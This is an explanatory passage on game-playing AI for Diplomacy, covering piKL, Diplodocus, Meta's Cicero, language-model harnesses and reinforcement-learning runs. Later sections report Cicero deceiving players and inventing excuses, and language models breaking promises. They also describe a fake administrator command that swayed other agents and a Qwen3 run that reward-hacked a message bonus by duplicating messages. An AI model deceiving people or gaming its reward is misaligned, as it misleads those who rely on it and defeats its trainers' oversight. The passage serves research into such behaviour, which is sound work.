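The second sum is the KL divergence from the anchor policy, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another cannot change the total, because otherwise a move in one direction or the other would raise it. This means that Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/anchor(a)] must have the same value c for every action the anchor allows. Rearranging gives

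π(a) = anchor(a) · exp[(Q(a) − c)/λ].

The constant c only scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, so

π(a) ∝ anchor(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

For example, suppose people choose a familiar move 80% of the time and an unusual one 20% of the time, and the moves are worth 0 and 1 respectively. With λ = 1, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × 2.72 ≈ 0.54, so the probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40. With λ = 0.2, the unusual move's weight rises to 0.2 × 148 ≈ 29.7, and the probabilities become about 0.03 and 0.97. A very large λ reproduces the human policy, and a λ near zero picks the better move. But a move that has zero probability under the human policy stays at zero, however good it is.

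The actions available in one turn of Diplomacy usually differ in value by much less than 1, so the useful values of λ are smaller too. If people choose two actions equally often but one is worth 0.01 more, piKL makes the better one 1.1 times as likely as the other with λ = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely with λ = 0.001.

Q in the formula depends on what the other six players do, and their best choices depend on everyone else's, so piKL works in rounds. In each round, every player draws an action from its current policy. Q(a) becomes the average score that action a would have earned against the others' draws so far, and the formula then gives each player a new policy. A smoothing term, which shrinks over time, keeps a few draws from changing the policies too much in the early rounds. Because every player's policy stays tied to the anchor, the calculation tends to settle on an equilibrium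 near human play.

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation alone and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it outscored search without a penalty by about 5% and predicted human orders about 6% better. However, the opponents only imitated people, and piKL was anchored to the same imitation policy, which gave it an obvious advantage.

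### Diplodocus

A single value of λ describes human players crudely, because some follow habits, others calculate, and the same person may do either depending on the position. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single value with a probability distribution. Its algorithm, DiL-piKL, draws a new λ for each player in every round of the calculation. If half the draws in the example above are 1 and half are 0.2, the player makes the better move with an average probability of about 0.69.

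The agent uses this mixture to predict the other players but chooses its own orders with a low λ, because copying human play exactly would be a poor way to win and the other players don't know how carefully the agent calculates. In the tests, it predicted the other players using λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, each equally likely, and chose its own orders with 0.0001. On the first turn it used larger values to make its openings more varied and more like people's.

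The researchers then replaced regret matching with DiL-piKL in DORA's self-play training and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. Unlike DeepNash's reference policy, the anchor never changed during training, because Diplodocus needed to stay near human play. With the fixed anchor, the value network learned what positions are worth when the players are competent and play reasonably like humans. A value network trained only on an imitation policy's games would value positions as if everyone kept making that policy's blunders. This matters in positions such as stalemate lines, which a player can hold only with accurate defence.

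The team also trained agents without the penalty, and these got worse at predicting human moves as training went on, even one that started from human play. Diplodocus-High, trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, became much stronger while its predictions stayed accurate. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a similar method for Hanabi. It uses a range of λ values to model players of different skill and a fixed human anchor to prevent drift.

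### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, who ranged from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. The organisers paid participants by the hour, not by results, to discourage cheating by collusion. The organisers also ended each game at random after several game years to keep it to a few hours, which made it hard to save a betrayal for the last turn.

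Four agents played 50 games each: Diplodocus-High; Diplodocus-Low, trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1; a retrained DORA; and BRBot, which learned the best response to a frozen model that imitates human players. The ranks below are based on Elo ratings and cover the 43 participants, human or program, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
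| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one played two games and the other only one. The highest-ranked human averaged 25% over 13 games, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. It also does not clearly show a difference between Diplodocus and BRBot, since the gap of four points is smaller than its standard error of almost six. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much stronger evidence of a difference, at nearly three standard errors.

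The four agents averaged about 22%, which left about 13% for each of the six people in a typical game. DORA also scored 13%, so the method that beat top players at the two-player version produced only an average player among six people.

Unfamiliar conventions may not be the whole reason. Three experts reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent was which. One thought DORA misjudged what people would do and didn't account for revenge, which fits with unfamiliar conventions being a cause. But another saw DORA make easily avoidable blunders even when it was working alone. Perhaps games with people led to positions it had rarely met in self-play.

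All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, although they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak. They also criticised Diplodocus-High for proposing its preferred alliance repeatedly after the other player had declined, and Diplodocus-Low for seeming to reconsider its allies every turn. BRBot signalled friendship to every power at once, which, as one expert pointed out, is the same as signalling nothing.

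### What an expert remembered

The anchor did not stop Diplodocus from finding moves that experienced players avoid. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes one from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, a related agent that also negotiates in ordinary language. Zijlstra recalled that Diplodocus, playing Germany, built fleets, although Germany is traditionally an army power. It sent them to Scandinavia and left its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack, because a Germany full of fleets did not look like a threat. In another game, as England, it abandoned its whole homeland, which left it unable to build new units, but it later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

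Zijlstra also described a betrayal by Diplodocus, which was playing Italy. It moved into one of his Austrian home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units where they stood, which had no tactical use and looked like an offer of alliance. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack. Diplodocus need not have planned this in advance. An agent that reconsiders its allies every turn can offer sincere-looking support while an alliance benefits it and attack as soon as an opening appears.

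These are one player's memories, and Dharna and colleagues were looking for surprises, so they don't show how often Diplodocus played this way. Still, people did learn from it. When he is under attack, Zijlstra now heads for defensible areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of putting his home centres first, and he says this helped him keep up with the agent for much of one tournament. He still won't copy the full German opening, because he suspects that it would raise his average score but could also ruin a game that would otherwise have gone well.

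## Cicero: Diplomacy with negotiation in ordinary language

In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before every move, so an agent that can't hold a conversation will struggle to find allies. Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2022, was the first program to play this form of the game at a strong human level. It combines a language model, which writes the messages, with a planner based on piKL, the search method that weighs expected score against closeness to human play.

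The planner chooses an intent, which is a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. The language model then writes a message to fit that intent, so it doesn't have to work out which moves are legal or wise.

### One turn

Suppose Cicero is playing Italy, and Austria has just asked for support into Bohemia. Cicero predicts what each of the other six players will do, based on the board, recent orders and its own conversations. It then picks the orders for its own units that should do best against those predictions, and these orders become its side of the intent.

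For Austria's side, Cicero looks for orders that Austria might plausibly agree to, meaning those that are reasonably likely according to both the planner's prediction and a model of what people tend to discuss at such a moment. It picks the ones that would help it most. If Austria could usefully support an Italian move into Bulgaria, the language model receives both countries' orders and might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" The intent also covers the next turn, but a model that imitates people chooses those orders because planning them properly would take too long.

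Several filters then check the candidate messages, and Cicero sends one that passes. It recomputes its intents after every message it sends or receives. When time runs out, it submits the orders it computed last.

Cicero also has to decide when to write. A model that copied the average player would have written too little, since the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. The researchers therefore added rules, such as having Cicero try to write to every player at the start of each turn in the first two game years. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game.

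### Labelling messages with intents

webDiplomacy supplied records of 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included dialogue, with about 12.9 million messages in total. The researchers took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, pretrained on internet text, and trained it to predict each message from the conversations, the board, the earlier orders and the sender's skill rating. During play they set the rating to the highest level so the model would imitate better players.

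The records contained messages and orders but no intents. The orders that the two players later submitted are unreliable labels for a message's intent, because players change their plans and sometimes lie. Suppose England promises to support France into Belgium and then attacks France. If the promise is labelled with the attack, the language model learns to promise France support when the plan is to attack it.

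The researchers instead trained a separate intent model to predict orders from conversations, and used its predictions as labels. They trained it on a "truthful" subset of the data, in which players' orders seemed to match their words. To find the lies, they used an early dialogue model to estimate how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

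The intent model labelled each message using only the conversation up to that point, so later changes of plan could not affect the label. The researchers also added invented messages in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders, which led the model to predict what would happen if the conversation had ended there in agreement.

On 194 messages that the researchers labelled by hand, the predictions included the orders under discussion 97% of the time, up from 77% for a basic version. Using the truthful subset added the last four percentage points.

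These labels pair England's false promise with an order to support France. The language model still trained on dishonest messages, but it learned to write a promise when the intent was to keep it.

### How a reply changes the plan

Dialogue affects Cicero's planning through the anchor policy, the model of human play that piKL stays close to. In Diplodocus, the anchor predicted people's orders from the board and recent moves. Cicero's anchor also takes the conversation as input, so a new message changes the planner's predictions of what people will do.

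In one example, Cicero is France and has been fighting England, though both would benefit from stopping. It proposes a truce, and the researchers compared three possible replies:

- England agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero now predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, so it pulls back its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
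- England refuses, saying it can't trust France. Cicero predicts an attack about 90% of the time. It sends its fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast.
- England agrees, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps the armies where they can defend, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

The last case shows why Cicero needs a planner as well as a model of human behaviour: pure imitation is easy to manipulate. In a test position, the imitation model gave England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had not agreed to this, and the model gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one.

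Cicero chooses its own orders a to maximise

u(a) + 0.003 · log anchor(a),

where u(a) is the expected final score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that after Russia's message the anchor gives Belgium 85% and Norway 10%. The second term then favours Belgium by 0.003 × log 8.5, or about 0.006. Cicero still goes to Norway if that raises its expected score by more than 0.6 percentage points.

To predict what another player will do, Cicero weighs what people usually do after such a conversation against what would benefit that player. It has no separate lie detector for other players' messages. It makes each prediction separately for the other six players, using only its conversation with the player in question. Otherwise it might predict France's moves as if France knew about a secret deal between Italy and Austria.

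The other players also make deals that Cicero can't see. To allow for these, it samples 1,000 combinations of their predicted orders and gives more weight to those in which the orders fit together as if the players had talked.

### Self-play without conversations

The planner needs a value network to estimate what a position is worth, and the researchers trained this network by self-play. Generating every conversation would have taken a great deal of computation, so the training games contained no messages, and the agents had to coordinate as if they had talked.

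Suppose two allies can take a province if one attacks and the other supports, and human allies choose each way of dividing the roles half the time. A network that predicts each player separately gives both a 50% chance of attacking, so in half of its predictions both attack or both support. A network that predicts both players together learns that one always attacks while the other supports, with each arrangement occurring half the time. It reproduces the coordination that the players achieved by talking, without using their messages as input.

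Bakhtin and colleagues trained a network to predict all seven players' orders together in this way and used it as a fixed, shared anchor for self-play. In the ideal version of the method, the probability of a combined set of orders a is

π(a) ∝ anchor(a) · exp[Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ)/λ],

where Qᵢ(aᵢ) is the expected score of player i's own orders and the sum covers all seven players. There are far too many combinations to list, so the researchers approximated this by sampling.

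In simulated games against six coordinating agents, an agent that used the resulting value network scored 55%, compared with 47% for one trained by Diplodocus's method. Against agents that acted independently, it did worse than the other agent, scoring 22% to 26%, presumably because it relied on cooperation that its opponents did not offer.

### What the filters caught

The language model often contradicted itself or discussed impossible moves. To catch such mistakes, the team created millions of flawed messages, for example by swapping place names or having a weaker model fill in missing words, and trained 16 classifiers to tell them from real ones. In a test on 362 messages, the classifiers together caught 83% of the nonsensical ones. In live games they rejected 53% of the language model's messages, including many that were probably fine.

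Another filter was meant to catch messages that didn't match the intent. It rejected a message if sending it would make Cicero's planned orders seem noticeably less likely. In testing, it caught 65% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected 24% of the other messages. The test included only 20 mismatches, so the 65% is a rough figure.

A third problem was that an honest message can give too much away. If Cicero plans to attack England, a message that matches its intent may prompt England to defend itself. The team therefore added a filter to compare eight candidate messages. It predicted how the recipient would respond to each and how well Cicero's planned orders would then do. When the differences were large enough, which happened about 15% of the time, it dropped the worst three. In 62% of the cases where experts preferred one message to another, they chose the one the filter had kept.

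Some mistakes still got through. In a test game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice, then said it was "not a fan" of the move. Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

### Message quality and league results

To measure what the intents contributed, two Diplomacy experts from the team rated unfiltered messages in 126 game situations without knowing which model had written each message.

| Information given to the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
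|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Knowing the board mostly stopped the model from describing impossible situations, while the intent mostly kept its messages in line with the plan.

Cicero then played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second to a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games.

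The researchers did not tell the players until afterwards that one of their opponents was a program, because some people in earlier no-press experiments had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. Before then, one player had voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but nobody did so during play. The researchers suspect that Cicero's mistakes passed as human ones partly because each negotiation lasted only five minutes.

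### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They had a strategic reason to do so because, according to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, honesty is more common and more useful in high-level play, where long-term plans depend on alliances.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed the published game transcripts in *AI Deception* and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed it. Later it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero won this game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another game, playing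 Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement.

The team defended Cicero by saying that its plans could change after it sent a message. Speaking for the team on Reddit, MetaAI_Official wrote that the agent does not always follow through on what it has discussed, but "does not intentionally lie". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, added that it had only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant each message when it sent it.

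Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero promised England its support only after planning the attack with Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers whether Cicero revised its intent after each message, so that every message was accurate when sent. The essay calls this an absurd way to think about deception, because the other player can't rely on an intention that can change every few seconds.

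The design explains much of this behaviour. In an intent, Cicero's own orders for the current turn are the ones it currently plans to play. It does not plan later turns, so when it promises lasting peace, the promise reflects what a person would probably say and do rather than a decision Cicero has made.

A promise has only a small influence on which orders Cicero chooses. If the anchor makes the promised orders 90 times as likely as a betrayal, the second term in Cicero's choice favours them by 0.003 × log 90, or about 0.014. Cicero will then break the promise if the estimated gain from doing so is more than 1.4 percentage points of score. For comparison, an average player scores 14.3%.

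An intent also leaves out third parties, so a message to England has to fit the planned orders of France and England but not Germany's. Cicero could therefore reassure England about the North Sea without contradicting the intent, even though it had helped to arrange the German attack. This may be what happened, though the filter for mismatched messages also missed about a third of them in testing.

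Intents also didn't prevent false statements about topics other than orders. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The team had blocked about 100 words and phrases to stop it from inventing a personal life, but the list didn't catch this reply.

Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who also described Diplodocus's betrayal, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans. If it had decided to attack a player, or to do something else the player would dislike, it stopped writing to them. He said this was because every honest message it could write revealed too much, so the filter rejected them all. The published filter drops only three of eight candidates, so other filters probably contributed. On the next turn, though, Cicero would often apologise and falsely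 claim not to have seen the player's message in time. This excuse helped it keep an ally it had just taken advantage of, and it worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it on the same person more than once.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, which does not require an intention to deceive. The team was denying that Cicero had such an intention. Park and colleagues' definition is more useful to a player deciding whether to trust Cicero, and by that definition the North Sea exchange looks like deception. But they chose striking examples, which can't show how often Cicero behaved this way.

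Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure how often players promised a move and then didn't make it. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and built a program to detect these broken promises. The program flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero.

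Only about half of the flagged messages were real broken promises, and the program could not detect lies about alliances. Cicero also wrote about twice as many messages as a human player. Counting all recipients, the program flagged about 1.3 broken promises per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person, so Cicero seems to have broken promises about as often as people did.

The players nonetheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor judges, correctly identifying only five lies among the messages people sent each other. They also knew that some of their opponents were programs, which may have made them suspicious.

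### Did talk or tactics win the games?

Cicero's conversations helped it coordinate. In the league games, Bakhtin and colleagues compared its final orders with the orders it would have given before any conversation on that turn. The final orders produced 2.6 successfully coordinated supported moves per game between Cicero and another player, up from 2.1. The human players in the same games managed 3.5.

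The team also simulated games with parts of Cicero removed. One Cicero scored 32.0% against six agents that imitated people, but only 13.7% if it sent no messages. The gain depended little on what Cicero said. It scored 35.5% without intents or filters, and 50.4% with rules that made it send about four times as many messages. The imitation agents had learned that people who write often tend to be friends, so Cicero could win their support by writing more.

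Six copies of Cicero were harder to persuade. Against them, the version that exchanged messages scored 15.7%, barely above an equal share, while a version that neither sent messages nor took any into account scored 10.5%. Conversation therefore still helped, but much less than in the games against imitation agents.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. Sending the best kind of message instead of random ones added only 0.2, which was not statistically significant. However, a program may be a poor audience for persuasion, so these games are weak evidence of how much talk helps against people.

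Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games with people. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. The supply centres are better evidence of Cicero's strength. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres and people with 1.0. As Turkey, the averages were 6.9 and 1.1. The gap was much smaller for France and Italy, but Cicero was ahead with every power.

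Cicero was less persuasive than people. The researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation, and counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient adopted a move that was not in their original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade each other, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy more than communication. The evidence mostly supports this, although some of the persuasion gap may reflect distrust of a program, since players could usually tell by the end of a game which opponents were copies of Cicero. The most direct test would be to play Cicero against people with its messages restricted. The researchers planned a small experiment in which Cicero could send only information about moves.

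Diplodocus scored 26–27% against people in games without messages, about the same as Cicero's 25.8% in games with them. The two agents faced different players under different conditions, so the similar scores don't show that Cicero's messages were useless. A silent agent might do much worse against people who can all negotiate.

Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's orders and did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. Bakhtin and colleagues identified this as a limitation, and it probably made Cicero less persuasive. A person may keep a disadvantageous promise in 1903 because they will need that ally in 1906. Cicero's value network took the board and recent orders as input but no messages, so its estimates could not reflect whether an attack had broken a promise.

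People may have sensed this. They marked 273 of their roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero as lies, but only 45 of roughly 2,280 to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it didn't hold grudges.

The intents also limited how Cicero could use language. They specified only moves, so the planner could not make Cicero ask a question, reveal information or explain a decision. The language model sometimes did these things anyway because it imitated human players, but it did them without strategic planning.

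## Language models playing and training on full Diplomacy

Cicero relied on a purpose-built planner and a language model trained on human Diplomacy games. A general language model has neither the planner nor this training, but it can play full-press Diplomacy through a harness, a program that describes the board in words and turns the model's replies into orders.

In June 2025, the technology publication Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a project that set 18 models against each other in this way, seven to a game. According to its launch article, the models that did best lied to and betrayed the others, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. These were impressions from watching games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness in detail and tries to measure such behaviour.

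### A board made of text

An ordinary Diplomacy program keeps track of the true position and applies the rules. Before each decision, the harness lists for the model who owns each supply centre, where every unit stands, and what all the players ordered in recent turns. This list alone is hard to use because the model would have to remember which provinces touch, so the harness adds an entry for each of the model's units. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, the entry lists the neighbouring provinces, the Austrian fleet in Trieste and the shortest route to the nearest supply centres.

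Players negotiate for several rounds before they move. In each round, all seven send messages at the same time, either privately or to everyone. Each model then chooses from a list of every legal order for its units. If a model replies too slowly or in a form the harness can't read, the harness retries the request. If that also fails, the harness orders the units to hold.

A language model has no memory between calls except what the harness puts back into its prompt. Each model therefore keeps a private diary and, after each round of negotiation, rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. The next prompt includes the diary, these ratings and the model's current goals.

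### Model size and prompting

Duffy and colleagues had 13 models each play 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The games ended in 1925 at the latest. A player's score was the number of years it survived plus its final number of supply centres, and a winner also got a point for each year left before 1925.

Larger models scored higher on average and the 24-billion-parameter models scored lowest, though many differences were within the margin of error. Scores also correlated (0.65) with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The game program rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Testing one model cost between $15 and $250.

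Prompting strongly affected play. With the original instructions, a small model, Mistral-Small, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, which is safe but captures nothing. The researchers rewrote the instructions three times, making them more aggressive each time, and the share of holds fell to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%. The last version described the units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". With that version, Devstral-Small won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3 of 10. Because scores depend on both the model and the prompt, the researchers used the plain instructions for their ranking.

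The two highest scorers were OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. The other powers rated o3 much more favourably than Kimi-K2, yet its lead was only 0.65 points with messages allowed, compared with 3.1 without them. The smaller lead could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. But Kimi-K2 may instead have gained more from talking, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

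### Replaying one turn

A full game requires a lot of text, and one lucky alliance can decide it. The researchers therefore also saved important positions and replayed a single turn 30 to 120 times under different conditions, a method they call Critical State Analysis. This uses about one-eightieth as much text as playing the same number of full games.

In one such test, it is 1920 and all six other powers, each played by Mistral-Small, regard Turkey as an enemy. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to improve its relations using a specified method. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy did little. Lies and sincere apologies worked better, and lies moved another power's rating of Turkey away from "enemy" 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command, which instructed the recipient to obey and reply "Yes, my liege", did so 31% of the time.

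The test measured only ratings, so it does not show that the other powers stopped attacking Turkey. It also used a single, fairly small model as the target. Still, the result points to a risk in training an agent against a frozen language model. If fake commands work better than honest arguments, the agent may well learn to use fake commands.

### Promises and orders

To measure betrayal, Duffy and colleagues used one copy of GPT-4o to pick out France's promises from its messages and another to check them against the orders that followed. They did this for four models, with eight games each. The table gives the share of promises that the second copy judged broken.

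| Model playing France | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The average rate per game ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the models considered the strategic drawbacks of keeping a promise, since they mostly kept the promises that restricted them least. Another possible explanation is that these promises were easier to carry out. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but to support an ally it must write one particular legal order on the right turn. The second copy of GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the models often wrote invalid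 orders, so some of the apparent betrayals were probably mistakes.

The rates are therefore better evidence of unreliability than of lying, though an ally loses the province either way. The accuracy of the judging is also uncertain. Three judges agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages, but all three were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so they could share errors. The rates can't be compared with those that Wongkamjan and colleagues measured for Cicero, which were shares of all messages, not of promises.

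Distinguishing a lie from a change of mind requires a record of what the player privately intended. *When Agents Lie*, a study of simpler repeated games, collected such records and found that in the most deceptive conditions, agents had already privately planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. Diplomacy diaries could support a similar test, but it would also need new games, since all four models in the table date from 2025 and their rates may not hold for current models.

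### Richelieu: practice stored as notes

None of those models improved with practice. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent of the same name that does, without any change to its language model. Before each turn, Richelieu judges which powers are allies or enemies and what they want, then sets itself a short-term goal. It searches its memory for past turns with a similar position and goal, and revises the goal based on how those turned out. During negotiation, it works through questions such as whether the other player is lying and whether to deceive them in return. After the turn, it stores the position, messages, orders and goal, with an evaluation that it updates as the consequences become clear.

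Richelieu fills this memory through self-play. Copies of it play all seven powers, and the stored turns become examples for later prompts. The researchers tested the effect of self-play in full-press games with three Richelieus and four Ciceros. Each Richelieu won 5.2% of games before self-play and 6.7% after it. GPT-4 with none of Richelieu's modules won 0.4%.

The four Ciceros each won 6.1% of the same games. With four Richelieus and three Ciceros, each Richelieu won 6.8% and each Cicero 6.0%. If each comparison used 1,000 games, the researchers' usual number, gaps this small could easily be chance. Richelieu also finished drawn games with the most centres more often than Cicero did, 8.6% of the time against 6.9% in the second comparison, so it probably had a slight edge.

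The improvement levelled off as the memory grew. Only a few past turns fit in a prompt, and the closest matches in a large memory may be nearly identical, so each adds little to the others. Guan and colleagues stress that Richelieu needs no human game records. Its memory was built without them, but GPT-4's training data probably included plenty of text about Diplomacy.

### DipLLM: one unit at a time

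*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) does change the language model's weights, but only for no-press play. DipLLM, which is based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, avoids the huge number of possible sets of orders by choosing for one unit at a time. Each prompt contains the board, the orders already chosen for earlier units and the legal orders for the next one. Nothing is lost in principle, because the probability of a full set of orders a¹ to aᴰ is the product of the separate choices:

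π(a¹, …, aᴰ) = π(a¹) · π(a²|a¹) · … · π(aᴰ|a¹, …, aᴰ⁻¹).

DipLLM's training data came from games played by DipNet, the older imitation network. piKL searched for orders in the positions from those games, with DipNet as the anchor. DipLLM played no games itself during training, but learned to reproduce the orders piKL chose, with more weight on those that scored better.

DipLLM's performance depended on both being trained and choosing its orders one at a time. Against six DipNets, it scored 29.4% with both, 9.9% without the training, and 0.8% when trained to write all its orders at once. In a mixed group of agents playing without search, it averaged 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero's network.

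Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. They estimated the amount of Cicero's data from the number of processors its developers used, since the exact amount is unpublished. The figure also understates the data DipLLM relied on, because it leaves out the human games used to train DipNet.

### Training Qwen3 on full-press games

Reinforcement learning on the full game, including messages, tests more directly how practice changes a negotiator. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed two such training runs in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The runs used Qwen3-235B, a 235-billion-parameter model, and the training cost about $30,000 overall.

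The setting was a version of Duffy and colleagues' harness in which the model acts by calling tools. It can check the board, list its units or their legal orders, send a message, submit its orders, write or read its diary, and look up the rules. Another tool, finish_phase, moves the game on. The model gets up to 40 turns in each phase and can make several tool calls per turn. A game lasts ten phases, so it ends no later than the start of the fourth game year. An ally betrayed in the third year therefore has little time to take revenge before the rewards stop.

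| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each supply centre gained or lost | +1.0 or −1.0 |
| Each centre above the starting number | +0.2 |
| Each message in a movement phase | +0.02 |
| Each message in a retreat or adjustment phase | −0.05 |
| Each malformed tool call | −0.1 |

The researchers trained the model with GRPO, which compares each game's reward with the average of its group, and used no KL penalty. Each training step used eight groups of 16 games, or 128 in all. Over 25 steps, each of the two runs produced 3,200 trajectories, the full records of the trained player's games, for a total of 6,400.

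Yan and colleagues do not report whether the other six players were also learning or stayed fixed during training. They say only that these players had the same random seed in all 16 games of a group. This makes comparisons within a group depend less on luck, but the games still diverge as soon as the trained model writes something different.

One run kept improving, while the other reached a plateau. Their rewards looked alike until about step 9. To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers fed the transcripts to a separate language model and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern. One feature already distinguished the two runs by step 6. It responded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase, which the model learned in the successful run but never in the failed one.

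That is a plausible cause of the failure. A player that doesn't know how to end a phase may spend its remaining turns on pointless calls, and its strategy is unlikely to improve until it has learned to use its tools. But the evidence is a correlation between two runs, and nobody repeated the failed run with the problem fixed. A simple check that needs no autoencoder would be to count successful calls to each tool during training.

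With the bonus of 0.02 per message, sending 50 messages adds as much reward as capturing one centre, which is worth 1.0. A player has enough turns to send that many in two movement phases without persuading anyone. GRPO can make the bonus matter more. If all 16 games in a group end with the same number of centres, but the model sends 30 extra messages in one of them, that game's reward is 0.6 higher. Subtracting the group average cancels the reward for centres, leaving that game with an advantage of about +0.56 and the others with about −0.04. Training then favours whatever the model did in the game with the extra messages.

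In the successful run, the model began to send copies of the last message, which are the easiest extra messages to write. This is reward hacking, since the model received the bonus for any message, however little it added to the negotiation. While checking the transcripts by hand, the researchers found that the model had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The two kinds of duplication increased together, and a simple text search confirmed both.

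Yan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking that overflows into similar but unrewarded actions. This could happen in at least two ways. The model may have learned a general habit of repeating its last tool call, which it also applied to the diary. Or duplicate diary entries may have occurred in games that scored well for other reasons, and GRPO reinforces everything the model wrote in a high-scoring game. A run without the message bonus would help to distinguish these explanations. Whatever the cause, fixing the bonus alone might not remove a habit that has already spread. Rewarding only messages that differ from earlier ones would stop exact repeats from earning the bonus, but a model could still reword the same message indefinitely.

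The model also increasingly wrote as an emperor in its messages, and references to Napoleon and royal titles rose sharply around step 13. It issued more ultimatums and switched languages mid-conversation more often. Some of this looks like language drift, which is unsurprising without a KL penalty, though the imperial style is still readable and suits the game.

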